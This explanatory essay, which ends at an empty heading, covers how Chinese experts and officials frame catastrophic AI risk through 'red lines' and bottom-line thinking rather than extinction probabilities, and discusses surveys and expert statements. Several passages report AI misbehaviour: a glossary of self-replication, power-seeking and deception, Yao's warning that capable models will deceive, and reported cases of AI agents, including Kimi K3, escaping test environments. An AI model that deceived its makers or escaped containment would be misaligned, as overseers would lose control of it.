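# Red lines and bottom-line thinking: how Chinese experts frame catastrophic AI risk

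## What do "red line", "bottom line" and "bottom-line thinking" mean in China?

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence will cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Scientists in China, the United States and Britain have all warned of it, though Chinese authors often call it "extreme risk". American and British debate often focuses on the probability that AI ends humanity. Chinese scientists who share the worry tend to name things that an AI system must never do, which they call red lines. Some also refer to bottom-line thinking, a Communist Party phrase for planning from the worst case.

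Chinese officials were already using "red line" and "bottom-line thinking" to talk about farmland, factory accidents, debt and epidemics before either phrase was applied to AI. Much of what the phrases mean in AI comes from those earlier uses.

### The three terms

A red line (红线) is a limit that nobody may cross under any circumstances. A bottom line (底线) is a minimum condition that people must preserve whatever else they trade away. English speakers easily misread "bottom line" because in English it means the final figure in a set of accounts or the main point of an argument. The Chinese word is closer to "floor". China Policy's *baseline thinking*, an analysis from August 2020, translates it as "baseline" and defines its everyday sense as an absolute limit on some value.

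Bottom-line thinking (底线思维) is the habit of working out how badly things could go, preparing for that, and still aiming for the best outcome. For example, a household has a red line if it refuses ever to borrow against its home, and a bottom line if it always keeps three months' expenses in the bank. It uses bottom-line thinking when it asks once a year what would happen if both earners lost their jobs.

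A bilingual glossary entry, Xi'an International Studies University's *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), gives the official English for bottom-line thinking as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". In the entry's Chinese text, a person skilled in it carefully calculates risks, estimates the worst that could happen, and accepts it. The English text keeps the risk assessment but omits the acceptance. Since the concept includes calculating risks, it would be wrong to treat bottom-line thinking as a refusal to weigh likelihoods. Accepting the worst case is reasonable advice about a recession but hard to apply to human extinction, where the only useful preparation is prevention.

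Party writers do not keep the terms strictly apart. According to a summary by the Centre for China Analysis and Strategy, an Indian think tank, the party theorist Xin Ming listed the bottom lines that officials must keep in mind in an essay for *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper: no challenge to party rule, no systemic financial risk, Chinese control of key technologies, no breach of environmental red lines, and no sacrifice of core national interests. His list of bottom lines therefore includes respecting red lines. The overlap makes sense, since a prohibition is often the practical way to protect a minimum, but it makes the choice of word in a Chinese document weak evidence of how strict a limit is meant to be.

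### Red lines outside AI

China's best-known red line is a minimum of 1.8 billion mu (120 million hectares) of farmland. The central government sets this figure, which became a binding target in the five-year plan that the National People's Congress approved in March 2006. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves the land-use plans that divide the total among the provinces. The national land survey for the end of 2019 counted about 1.918 billion mu, which was above the red line but about 113 million mu less than ten years earlier.

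The penalty for a breach depends on who commits it. Each provincial governor is responsible for meeting the province's quota. If a province fails its assessment, the State Council orders it to replace the missing land and suspends approvals for converting farmland in the cities and counties at fault until it has done so. Anyone who illegally occupies a large area of farmland and ruins it can go to prison for up to five years. There is no separate penalty for falling below the national figure. That limit works, to the extent it does, because surveyors can measure farmland and lower levels of government are penalized for shortfalls.

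The red line for workplace safety has no numerical threshold. The Institute of Party History and Literature's *习近平关于防范风险挑战、应对突发事件论述摘编* (2020), an official collection of Xi Jinping's remarks on risk and emergencies, includes his July 2016 instruction that development must never sacrifice safety, which he called a red line. In a November 2013 speech, after an oil pipeline leaked and exploded in Qingdao, Xi had called for enforcing safety with a "one-vote veto". In Chinese administration, this means that failure on one measure cancels good results on all the others, so economic growth cannot make up for a fatal accident.

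The principle did not stop the accidents. In August 2015, when it was nearly two years old, a warehouse of dangerous chemicals exploded in the port of Tianjin and killed more than 160 people. Xi wrote that this and other recent disasters had again exposed serious problems. Getting people to stay within the limit took inspectors, permits and dismissals, as well as a declaration that it was absolute.

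### How the party came to use bottom-line thinking

In an early statement from the same collection, made at the Central Economic Work Conference of 10 December 2013, Xi told officials to prepare for the bad in everything and strive for the best result. This came under the heading of upholding bottom-line thinking. AI scientists now use the phrase to argue for caution, but Xi's examples were economic and partly about protecting growth. He told officials to keep growth from falling below the bottom line, while accepting that it would be slower than before. They were also to watch local government debt, the property market and shadow banks so that a local problem did not become a national one.

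Party scholars have since traced the idea further back. Hangzhou Normal University's *党委理论学习中心组学习资料汇编* (2021), a reader for party study sessions, has a chapter on Xi's bottom-line thinking during his years in Zhejiang, the province he led in the 2000s. Kong (2022), in *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考*, goes back to Mao Zedong, who insisted on basing policy on the worst possibility, and quotes Xi's praise of that habit as important political experience and wisdom. Zhang Weiwei, a Fudan University scholar close to the leadership, traces the idea from Mao through Deng Xiaoping to Xi, according to China Policy. Mao may well have had this habit, but these accounts all date from after the phrase became associated with Xi, when it was natural for party scholars to look for distinguished precedents.

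Xi explained bottom-line thinking in a speech to senior officials on 5 January 2018, which the Institute of Party History and Literature reproduces in part. He compared preventing major risks to reinforcing the base of a wooden bucket, because a bucket with one short stave cannot be full, but one with a hole in its base holds nothing. He said officials should guard against every kind of risk but concentrate on those that could delay or break off China's national rejuvenation. This, he said, was the "fundamental meaning" of the bottom-line thinking he kept stressing.

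That definition ranks dangers by what they would destroy and leaves out likelihood, though officials could still consider it. In December 2015, Xi gave a related warning that a large country must never make a "subversive" mistake on a fundamental question, because such a mistake could not be reversed or repaired. This is about as close as party language comes to the idea of an existential catastrophe, an irreversible loss of everything that matters. But Xi was concerned with the party's rule and the country's rise, and did not mention human survival.

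In the 2018 speech, Xi also told officials to guard against "black swans", rare shocks that almost nobody expects, and "grey rhinos", large and visible dangers that people ignore until they cause harm. Both terms have been used alongside the concept ever since. Xi later recalled that he had listed sixteen specific risks in eight areas that day, including a major infectious disease like SARS.

Covid-19, two years later, was a fair test of the method. The list already included this worst case, but China Policy argues that local officials run a severe political risk when they depart from the party's line, as they would have by raising the alarm over an unknown virus in Wuhan. Planning for the worst case only helps if people are free to report that it has begun.

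Xi made "bottom-line thinking" compulsory vocabulary on 21 January 2019, when he addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at a Central Party School seminar on bottom-line thinking and the prevention of major risks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has translated the state news agency Xinhua's account of the speech as *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. Xi discussed seven fields of risk: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the party itself. He again mentioned black swans and grey rhinos. He called risk prevention a political duty of party committees and officials at every level, and said they should master six kinds of thinking: strategic, historical, dialectical, innovative, rule-of-law and bottom-line.

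AI was a minor topic in the speech. Under science and technology, Xi called for an early warning and monitoring system and faster legislation, and he named artificial intelligence first among the areas to cover, before gene editing, medical diagnostics, self-driving vehicles, drones and service robots. But he gave AI only part of one sentence, and said far more about housing, unemployment, bankrupt firms and the political education of the young. Reporters at the time read the event as a response to the trade war with the United States, as the South China Morning Post did in *Beijing tells cadres to prepare for the worst*.

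Within about four months of the speech, the instruction had reached township level, where the party committee of Niangziguan issued its own programme for carrying it out. The programme appears in CSIS's *How the CCP Governs*. Xi's wording had grown harsher by 2023, when he told the National Security Commission to adhere to bottom-line thinking and "worst-case scenario thinking", and to prepare for "perilous, stormy seas", in the translation quoted in The Week's *Xi Jinping tells national security team to prepare for 'worst-case scenario'*. By the time ChatGPT set off a public argument about AI risk in China, officials and the academics who advised them already knew the phrase "bottom-line thinking".

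### How the words reached AI

In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI that "safety is the bottom line that must be upheld," according to *AI Safety in China #1*. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies and promotes AI safety, publishes the newsletter.

In October 2023 Concordia AI published its first general report on AI safety in China, which described bottom-line thinking as a distinctive Chinese contribution to the discussion of AI risk that several leading experts had emphasised. The report's summary doesn't name these experts, so it is better evidence that the phrase was in use than of who used it. The report also compared the concept to the precautionary principle in European policymaking, which allows regulators to act against a serious possible harm before science has settled how likely it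 is. The two are alike in that neither waits for a firm probability. But the precautionary principle is mostly about whether a product or practice may go ahead, while bottom-line thinking, as Xi explains it, is mostly about being prepared. He also regularly pairs it with a demand for more development, and an official could follow it faithfully without ever delaying an AI model.

Concordia AI also takes part in the events it describes. Its second general report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), discloses that the organisation advises on policy and has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. One of Concordia AI's stated aims is to promote international cooperation, which gives it some reason to present a party phrase as a counterpart to a European one, though this does not make the comparison wrong.

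Soon afterwards, in January 2024, Premier Li Qiang spoke of red lines that AI must not cross while answering a question at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In March, Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on a list of five prohibited kinds of AI behaviour. They were meeting in Beijing for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that began in 2023. Li used the term in public before the scientists published their list, which counts against a simple account in which scientists coined the language and the state adopted it.

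Some scientists addressed their warnings directly to party readers. In late 2023, Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi and other leaders on AI in 2018, wrote two articles for newspapers under the Central Party School and the party's publicity department. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, he raised the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) could lead to the "extinction of humanity".

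Statements about bottom lines can be hard to translate because Chinese has one word, 安全, for both safety (the system does no harm) and security (nobody attacks or subverts the system). When Zhuang Rongwen, the head of China's internet regulator, promised in August 2024 to maintain bottom lines for AI by developing standards, *AI Safety in China #17* translated the phrase as "safety/security bottom lines". His agency also polices online content, so its bottom lines may concern what a chatbot writes about politics at least as much as whether anyone can switch it off.

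The terms below recur in Chinese and international documents on AI.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Red line (红线) | For AI, a prohibited behaviour or an intolerable level of risk |
| Yellow line | An early-warning threshold below a red line, which triggers stronger safeguards |
| Loss of control (失控) | People can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop an AI system |
| Autonomous replication | An AI system makes working copies of itself without human approval |
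| Power-seeking | An AI system acts to gain resources or influence beyond what its task allows |
| Deception | An AI system misleads its makers or testers about what it can do or is doing |
| Weapons assistance | An AI system substantially helps people to make weapons of mass destruction |

### Probability-of-extinction estimates

The other vocabulary is numerical. A probability-of-extinction estimate, often called p(doom), is someone's estimate of the chance that AI ends humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put it at 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. Such figures are judgements, because there are no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate. Two people's estimates are comparable only if they refer to the same outcome and the same deadline. Many Western warnings give no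 probability. The best-known is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which calls for making the risk of extinction a global priority. Its signatories include Chinese scientists.

### Who the main experts are

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2000. Zhang Ya-Qin is a Tsinghua dean and a former president of the search company Baidu. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar, is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. He spoke at the same Security Council meeting as Ambassador Zhang and signed the extinction statement. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute that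 builds large models and studies their dangers.

Two official bodies come up nearly as often. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry.

Most of these people work close to the government, and none is a dissident. How much the leadership listens to them is harder to judge. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It concluded that they appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, and that a speech by Xi suggests they may be influencing the leadership's thinking.

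## Do Chinese experts avoid giving a probability of extinction?

Chinese experts mostly avoid giving a probability of extinction, but they do discuss the subject. The best-known Chinese experts on AI safety do not deny that AI could end humanity, and several have used the word "extinction" in public or signed texts that use it. None of the statements described below contains a percentage for extinction, though a Chinese lecture or interview that does may well exist.

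In 2025 Thomas Mahnken, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, told a congressional hearing that he suspected China was having no parallel conversation about the risks of AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay that draws mainly on Chinese-language speeches and articles, quotes him as an example of what people assume when they don't read Chinese.

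### What the experts have said

Zeng Yi has spoken most plainly about extinction. In his July 2023 briefing to the UN Security Council, he said that the risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" would be present in both the short term and the long term. He added that people had not yet given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) any practical reason to protect them, and that doing so might take decades. He gave no date for the danger itself. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces the passage, along with a 2024 interview in which Zeng said a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. MIRI is an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it picked quotations that suggest China would cooperate. But the briefing also appeared in the *Global Times*,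 a party-owned newspaper, so Zeng was hardly saying something different at home.

Andrew Yao prefers the phrase "existential risks", which he used in June 2025 when he warned that large models will deceive people once they become intelligent enough. A month later, he told Yicai that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was arriving faster than expected (*AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He also said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms and that nobody can predict how it will change society. He gave no probability or year for any of this.

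Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. In a May 2024 article in *Science*, Zhang, Yao, Xue Lan, Geoffrey Hinton and others named human extinction as a possible result of unchecked AI development, though Zhang, Yao and Xue seldom use the word "extinction" when speaking for themselves.

Zhang has not given a percentage for the risk of extinction, but he clearly has no general objection to forecasts or numbers. In an interview reported by the World Internet Conference (2026), he predicted that people might work only two days a week in about ten years, for the same pay or more, and that robots could outnumber humans within the decade. At the London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in April 2026, he and the other scientists warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack capabilities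 of states within a year, according to his institute's account, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). He has also backed a minimum share of company staff or funding for AI safety, as have the investor Kai-Fu Lee and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their figures ranged from 10 to 20 per cent, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

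Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy, has consistently expected AGI around 2045, according to Logogram. In a 2015 article he argued that nothing fundamental prevented machines from surpassing the human brain, and said it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils". He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but has since said it is better to build stronger shields than to blunt the spear.

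Zhou Bowen's main complaint is that safety work lags behind capability work. His "AI-45° Law" holds that the two should improve at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. This is a loosely quantitative standard for the pace of research, but it doesn't estimate the danger.

Zhang Bo, who helped found the field of AI in China at Tsinghua in 1978, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. He has since said that if machines become more intelligent than humans, "we will lose control over them". He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.

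| Expert | Danger he has named, alone or in a joint text | Date he has given |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Extinction | None for the danger |
| Andrew Yao | Extinction; deception by AI models | Within a year, for cyberattacks (joint statement) |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Extinction | Within a year, for cyberattacks (joint statement) |
| Xue Lan | Extinction | None |
| Huang Tiejun | Sudden disasters and slow, hard-to-measure harm | About 2045, for AGI |
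| Zhou Bowen | Safety falling behind capability | None |
| Zhang Bo | Loss of control | None |

Some of these warnings, taken literally, are stronger than a percentage would be, because they present an outcome as certain once a condition is met. Zhang Bo said that people will lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves, and Yao said that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive. To turn such a warning into a probability of extinction, one would need the chance that the condition is ever met and the chance that deception or loss of control then kills everyone, since people could lose control of an AI system and survive.

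### The Sanders panel

The closest thing to a direct test was a public discussion that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill on 29 April 2026. Max Tegmark and David Krueger, two academics from North American universities, took part, and Zeng and Xue joined from Beijing. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

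Sanders asked whether Hinton was exaggerating when he gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, or Yao when he spoke of existential risks. Tegmark, who answered first, thought the risk was probably a lot higher than 20 per cent if development went ahead without regulation. Zeng then agreed with the concern but gave no figure. He said nobody has scientific evidence, or a practical method, for keeping a superintelligence from bringing catastrophic risk. When Sanders pressed him, he said continuing as now without such evidence was "really dangerous". Krueger then put the risk above 50 per cent if nobody acts.

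Zeng did not refuse to give his own estimate, since Sanders never asked him for one. But after hearing Tegmark offer a figure, Zeng chose a different kind of argument. By his reasoning, developers have to show that a superintelligence would be safe, and until they do, building one is dangerous whatever the odds.

Later in the discussion, Zeng made this harder to apply by saying that a completely safe AI may be impossible, citing results by the logicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Those results rule out a general method for settling every question about every program, but they leave open whether engineers could prove a particular system safe. If Zeng is right, somebody has to decide how much evidence of safety is enough, which is difficult without some view of how likely the remaining danger is.

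He also said he disagreed with Krueger's less hopeful view of the future, because a superintelligence could turn out to be "super altruistic" if people design it well and learn to treat other species better.

The North Americans' figures are less comparable than they seem. Hinton's, as Sanders quoted it, was for AI wiping out humanity, while Tegmark spoke of ending "civilization as we know it", which some people could survive. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes Americans generally using such figures just as loosely. The figures indicate how worried a person is, and Zeng conveyed much the same thing without giving a number.

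The Carnegie Endowment describes Xue as an important outside adviser to the State Council. Sanders did not ask him the extinction question, so his silence on it means little. Sanders did ask whether countries had worked together effectively to address the threat, and Xue said they had not. The first reason he gave was that AI risks are uncertain, so people cannot see what lies ahead.

A week later Xue's institute published its own account, Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It credits all four speakers with the view that uncontrollable AI is a plausible outcome rather than distant science fiction, and that current assessments may understate the danger. Xue's recorded answers make weaker claims. Still, the institute published those conclusions under the name of one of China's leading universities, which would be odd if the subject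 were taboo.

### How typical these experts are

Much of the English-language evidence on Chinese experts comes through Concordia AI's reports, its newsletter AI Safety in China, and its website of translated remarks, from which MIRI took Zeng's comparison with ants. Concordia AI and MIRI both look for experts who worry about catastrophic risk and have little reason to collect the views of those who dismiss it. The central statements do not depend on either organisation, since the UN briefing appeared in a Chinese newspaper and a transcript of the panel is public. It is harder to establish how many other Chinese researchers agree with them.

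*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews in which participants who knew the Chinese research community reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a runaway process of AI speeding up its own improvement. One professor from China said that people on the social media site Weibo did not think it possible, and that Chinese companies just wanted to make money from AI. The interviewers call their international data limited. They heard similar doubts from Germany and Britain, so the exception may be Silicon Valley rather than China.

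China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against reading too much into shared vocabulary. It says Western researchers have been too ready to believe that Chinese and Western safety concerns are converging, and its main example is a safety pledge that Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The warning is fair for companies and officials but applies less to Zeng, who has said what he means by extinction.

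### Surveys of Chinese opinion

Concordia AI's 2023 report cited Zeng and Sun's survey, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (2023). Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, and circulated the questionnaire partly through WeChat contacts. About 29 per cent of the respondents were AI scholars or developers, and the rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other occupations.

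They asked whether "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level, poses an existential risk to humans, and 68 per cent said yes. Among the 63 respondents who held honours from Chinese academic bodies in AI and computing, the figure was 72 per cent. Yet 77 per cent of all respondents said that strong AI should be developed, and about 69 per cent thought it could coexist harmoniously with people. Many respondents must therefore have thought that strong AI poses an existential risk and should still be developed.

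Concordia AI took this to suggest that respondents thought the risks were controllable. Respondents may also have thought the risks small or remote. Zeng and Sun asked whether there was a risk, not how large it was, so someone who put it at 1 per cent and someone who put it at 90 per cent could both have answered yes. They did ask when strong AI would arrive, and the most popular answer was 2050, followed by some time after 2120.

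A later survey of students seems to contradict this one. In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Of these, 17 per cent agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, and 64 per cent disagreed. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics.

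The two results conflict less than they appear to. Zeng and Sun asked about a machine that already equals or surpasses humans, whereas only half of the students believed AI would ever be more intelligent than people. The samples also differ. The students did have some concern about existential risk. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned them most, it received the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

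In an American poll whose wording Corvino and Li followed closely, 44 per cent of respondents thought extinction by AI very or somewhat likely, a far higher share than among the Chinese students. But when another pollster asked American adults to rank the causes of extinction, they also put AI at the bottom. Corvino and Li warn that people in an authoritarian state may give the answers they think are expected, and their respondents had to supply WeChat IDs to be paid. But the students had less reason to be guarded about extinction than about government regulation, which 85 per cent of them supported.

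Other polls add little on extinction. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that in a March 2024 poll by *The Paper*, a state-backed news outlet, 63 per cent of respondents thought AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. But the poll did not define "loss of control", and more than two-thirds of the respondents were under 35. In 2023 one of Zeng's research centres asked Chinese respondents about the pause letter. Corvino and Li report that 27 per cent supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, while 91 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in public-facing services.

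People can strongly support a rule and still accept a specific case that conflicts with it. In *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, Chinese respondents agreed fairly strongly (5.49 out of 7 on average) that machines must never decide matters of life and death without human control. They also leaned towards calling it appropriate (4.98 out of 7 on average) for an AI defence system to destroy enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

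### When researchers are asked for a number

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey received 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of those contacted. Each participant who got an extinction question saw one of three versions, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

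For that outcome from future AI advances in general, the median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent. The median was also 5 per cent when the question set a limit of 100 years. When the question specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean to 19 per cent. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different researchers answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group gave higher estimates when the question described how the disaster would happen. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such problems and cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question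 was asked.

The median extinction estimate was 10 per cent among participants who took their first degree in Asia and 5 per cent among those who took it in North America or Europe. On a separate question about AI's long-run effects, the Asian group also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15 per cent, against 10 per cent for the North American group), so it was not simply more pessimistic.

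Grace and colleagues do not report China separately, so their results cannot show whether researchers there answer differently. Their Asian group covers graduates from across the continent, some of whom will have since moved to American or European laboratories. But the group very probably includes many Chinese graduates, and its members gave percentages when promised anonymity. Chinese scientists are therefore unlikely to be simply unused to thinking about extinction in percentages. A scientist who gives no figure in front of a senator or the Security Council may still have one in mind.

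## Why would an expert in China choose prohibitions over probabilities?

Few Chinese scientists, if any, have publicly explained why they name forbidden behaviours instead of estimating the chance of extinction. Five explanations are plausible: the vocabulary that officials accept, the lack of data, the search for agreement, the habits of Chinese regulators, and distance from American talk of doom. Only the lack of data comes close to something Chinese experts have said, and the other four are mostly inferences from their circumstances. The fullest first-hand argument for red lines comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to China.

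### Speaking in terms officials accept

A Chinese scientist who warns about the worst case is doing what Xi told every senior official to do, which makes the warning easier to deliver. Scientists in China have good reason to care how officials hear them. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies and often have a stronger voice in policy than their American peers, whereas company executives dominate the American debate. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, similarly said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Chinese AI* that technology and policy circles are intertwined in all of China's AI cities, while the gap between Silicon Valley and Washington is much wider.

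Officials talk about AI this way. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay telling readers to seize AI's opportunities but recognise its risks and "hold the bottom line" (守牢底线), according to the financial news site JRJ. The state-run news site Guangming Online (光明网) reported in *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) that Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, had listed five security challenges from AI earlier that month. One was an "extreme loss-of-control risk" that called for high vigilance. Wang cited recent cases of AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked real systems, but gave no probability.

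Prohibitions also suit a government determined to keep building AI. Chinese policy advisers often repeat a party saying that Sheehan translates as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." An adviser can name a few forbidden behaviours without challenging the rest of the AI programme, but one who put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent would have to explain why China should build advanced AI at all.

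This explains why the vocabulary would be useful, but it does not show that any scientist chose it for that reason. According to Logogram, prudent experts avoid contradicting party guidelines but have considerable leeway on subjects where the leadership has not settled its view. They seem to have that leeway on extinction, since a party-owned newspaper printed Zeng Yi's warning about it. Gao Wen did not need party phrases to warn about AI either. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors argued that if an AI system improved itself until it far surpassed people, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures.

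In at least one case, Chinese leaders may have adopted their wording from experts. In September 2021, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which Xue Lan chaired, called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative used almost the same words in October 2023. Sheehan notes that party leaders had long spoken of "controllable" AI, but apparently meant national control over the technology.

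When a scientist borrows the official phrase "bottom line", officials may think of a different danger from the one the scientist means. The first of the six dangers in Chen's essay, for example, was that hostile forces would use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours.

### The lack of data

Some experts may prefer not to give a percentage for extinction risk because there are no past cases to count, so any figure is a judgement. In the discussion with Senator Sanders, Zeng and Xue both stressed how little anyone knows, but neither gave that as a reason for withholding a number.

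In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong Ting (2025) starts from the usual order of events in technology policy, in which experts identify a danger and governments then design a response. With nuclear weapons, experts could measure blast, radiation and fallout. With climate change, they have measurable indicators and an increasingly solid scientific consensus. With AI, nobody can convince everyone else of what the greatest danger is: mass unemployment, algorithmic discrimination, a takeover by superintelligence, or something no one has thought of.

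Dong argues that this gap turns risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship", because each party can promote the definition that suits it. American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI extends Europe's regulatory expertise in data protection. China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong applies the same analysis to companies and academic professions, and concludes that people now construct an account of the risk first and deduce the technical threats from it, which reverses the usual order.

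If Dong is right, a percentage would not settle the argument, because other governments would ask who produced it and what that party stood to gain. The same suspicion applies to red lines, because a list of prohibitions tries to answer which uses of AI count as an "unacceptable risk", and Dong includes that among the contested questions. Dong recommends neither percentages nor red lines as the common language, and would rather let different systems of governance compete and learn from one another. The essay says that technical research, contingency plans and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risk.

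A lack of data can't explain why scientists in one country would be more reluctant to estimate the risk of extinction, though it is a good reason for anyone to distrust such an estimate. Geoffrey Hinton gives a number even though he has no more data than Zeng, and Huang Tiejun gives a date for AGI with no record of past superintelligences to consult.

Researchers can observe a model escaping from a test environment but not a rate of human extinction by AI, which helps explain the appeal of naming behaviours. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model made by Moonshot, got around such an environment at the British AI Security Institute in August 2026. This single case is direct evidence about whether developers can keep a model inside the limits they set, though it is weak evidence about the chance of catastrophe.

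### Agreement between people who disagree about the odds

People can support the same prohibition even if they disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. Suppose that forbidding AI systems to copy themselves without permission would cost companies a billion dollars a year, and that a disaster caused by such copying would cost a trillion. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the ban is worthwhile for anyone who puts the yearly chance of disaster above one in a thousand. Two people who put that chance at 1 per cent and 50 per cent could therefore both support the ban without resolving their disagreement.

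This would be useful within China as well as between countries. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility, while Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. Four months earlier, Yao and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, had both signed a list of red lines produced at the scientists' meeting in Beijing. That joint statement would have been harder to write if the signatories had needed to agree on a probability or a date.

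The arithmetic works only when a prohibition means giving up little. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases and make them rich would see a ban on building it as a large sacrifice, so the odds would matter again. People can also agree without prohibiting anything. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 attracted Chinese and Western signatures because it included no probabilities or rules.

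The search for agreement explains joint documents better than it explains what scientists say alone, because a group must find words that all its members accept. Zeng was under no such pressure when he spoke for himself. Whether governments can agree on red lines as readily as scientists did is a separate question, and Dong considers a unified framework for governing AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary".

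### The habits of Chinese regulators

Chinese officials often govern by setting minimum standards and listing forbidden acts, as they did for farmland and workplace safety. An expert who advises them might reasonably propose the kind of rule they know how to enforce. Many experts do advise them. Tse, for example, said Concordia AI sits on national standards committees and advises government bodies.

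The third version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 14 September 2026, seems to fit this pattern. In a state television interview published by Guangming Online as *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer said the framework spelled out prohibited acts and drew red lines, particularly for downloading and using open-source models. In May the internet regulator and other agencies had issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, these require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and give users the final decision.

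But Wen Yuheng, the law scholar from the China University of Political Science and Law who was the guest in the television interview, described a much more flexible system. The framework is not compulsory, though he said regulators could use it as a standard for judging companies. He wanted a "dynamic balance" between safety and innovation, with stricter measures for riskier projects and looser ones for less risky projects. That requires regulators to estimate how risky each project is. Chinese administrators therefore use graded judgements as well as prohibitions, and a scientist who wanted to address them in familiar terms could choose either.

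Other governments use prohibitions too. The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices outright, and American regulators keep aircraft and medicines off the market until manufacturers show that their products meet safety standards. Administrative habit may make red lines feel natural to Chinese experts, but none of the experts discussed here has cited it as a reason.

### Distance from American talk of doom

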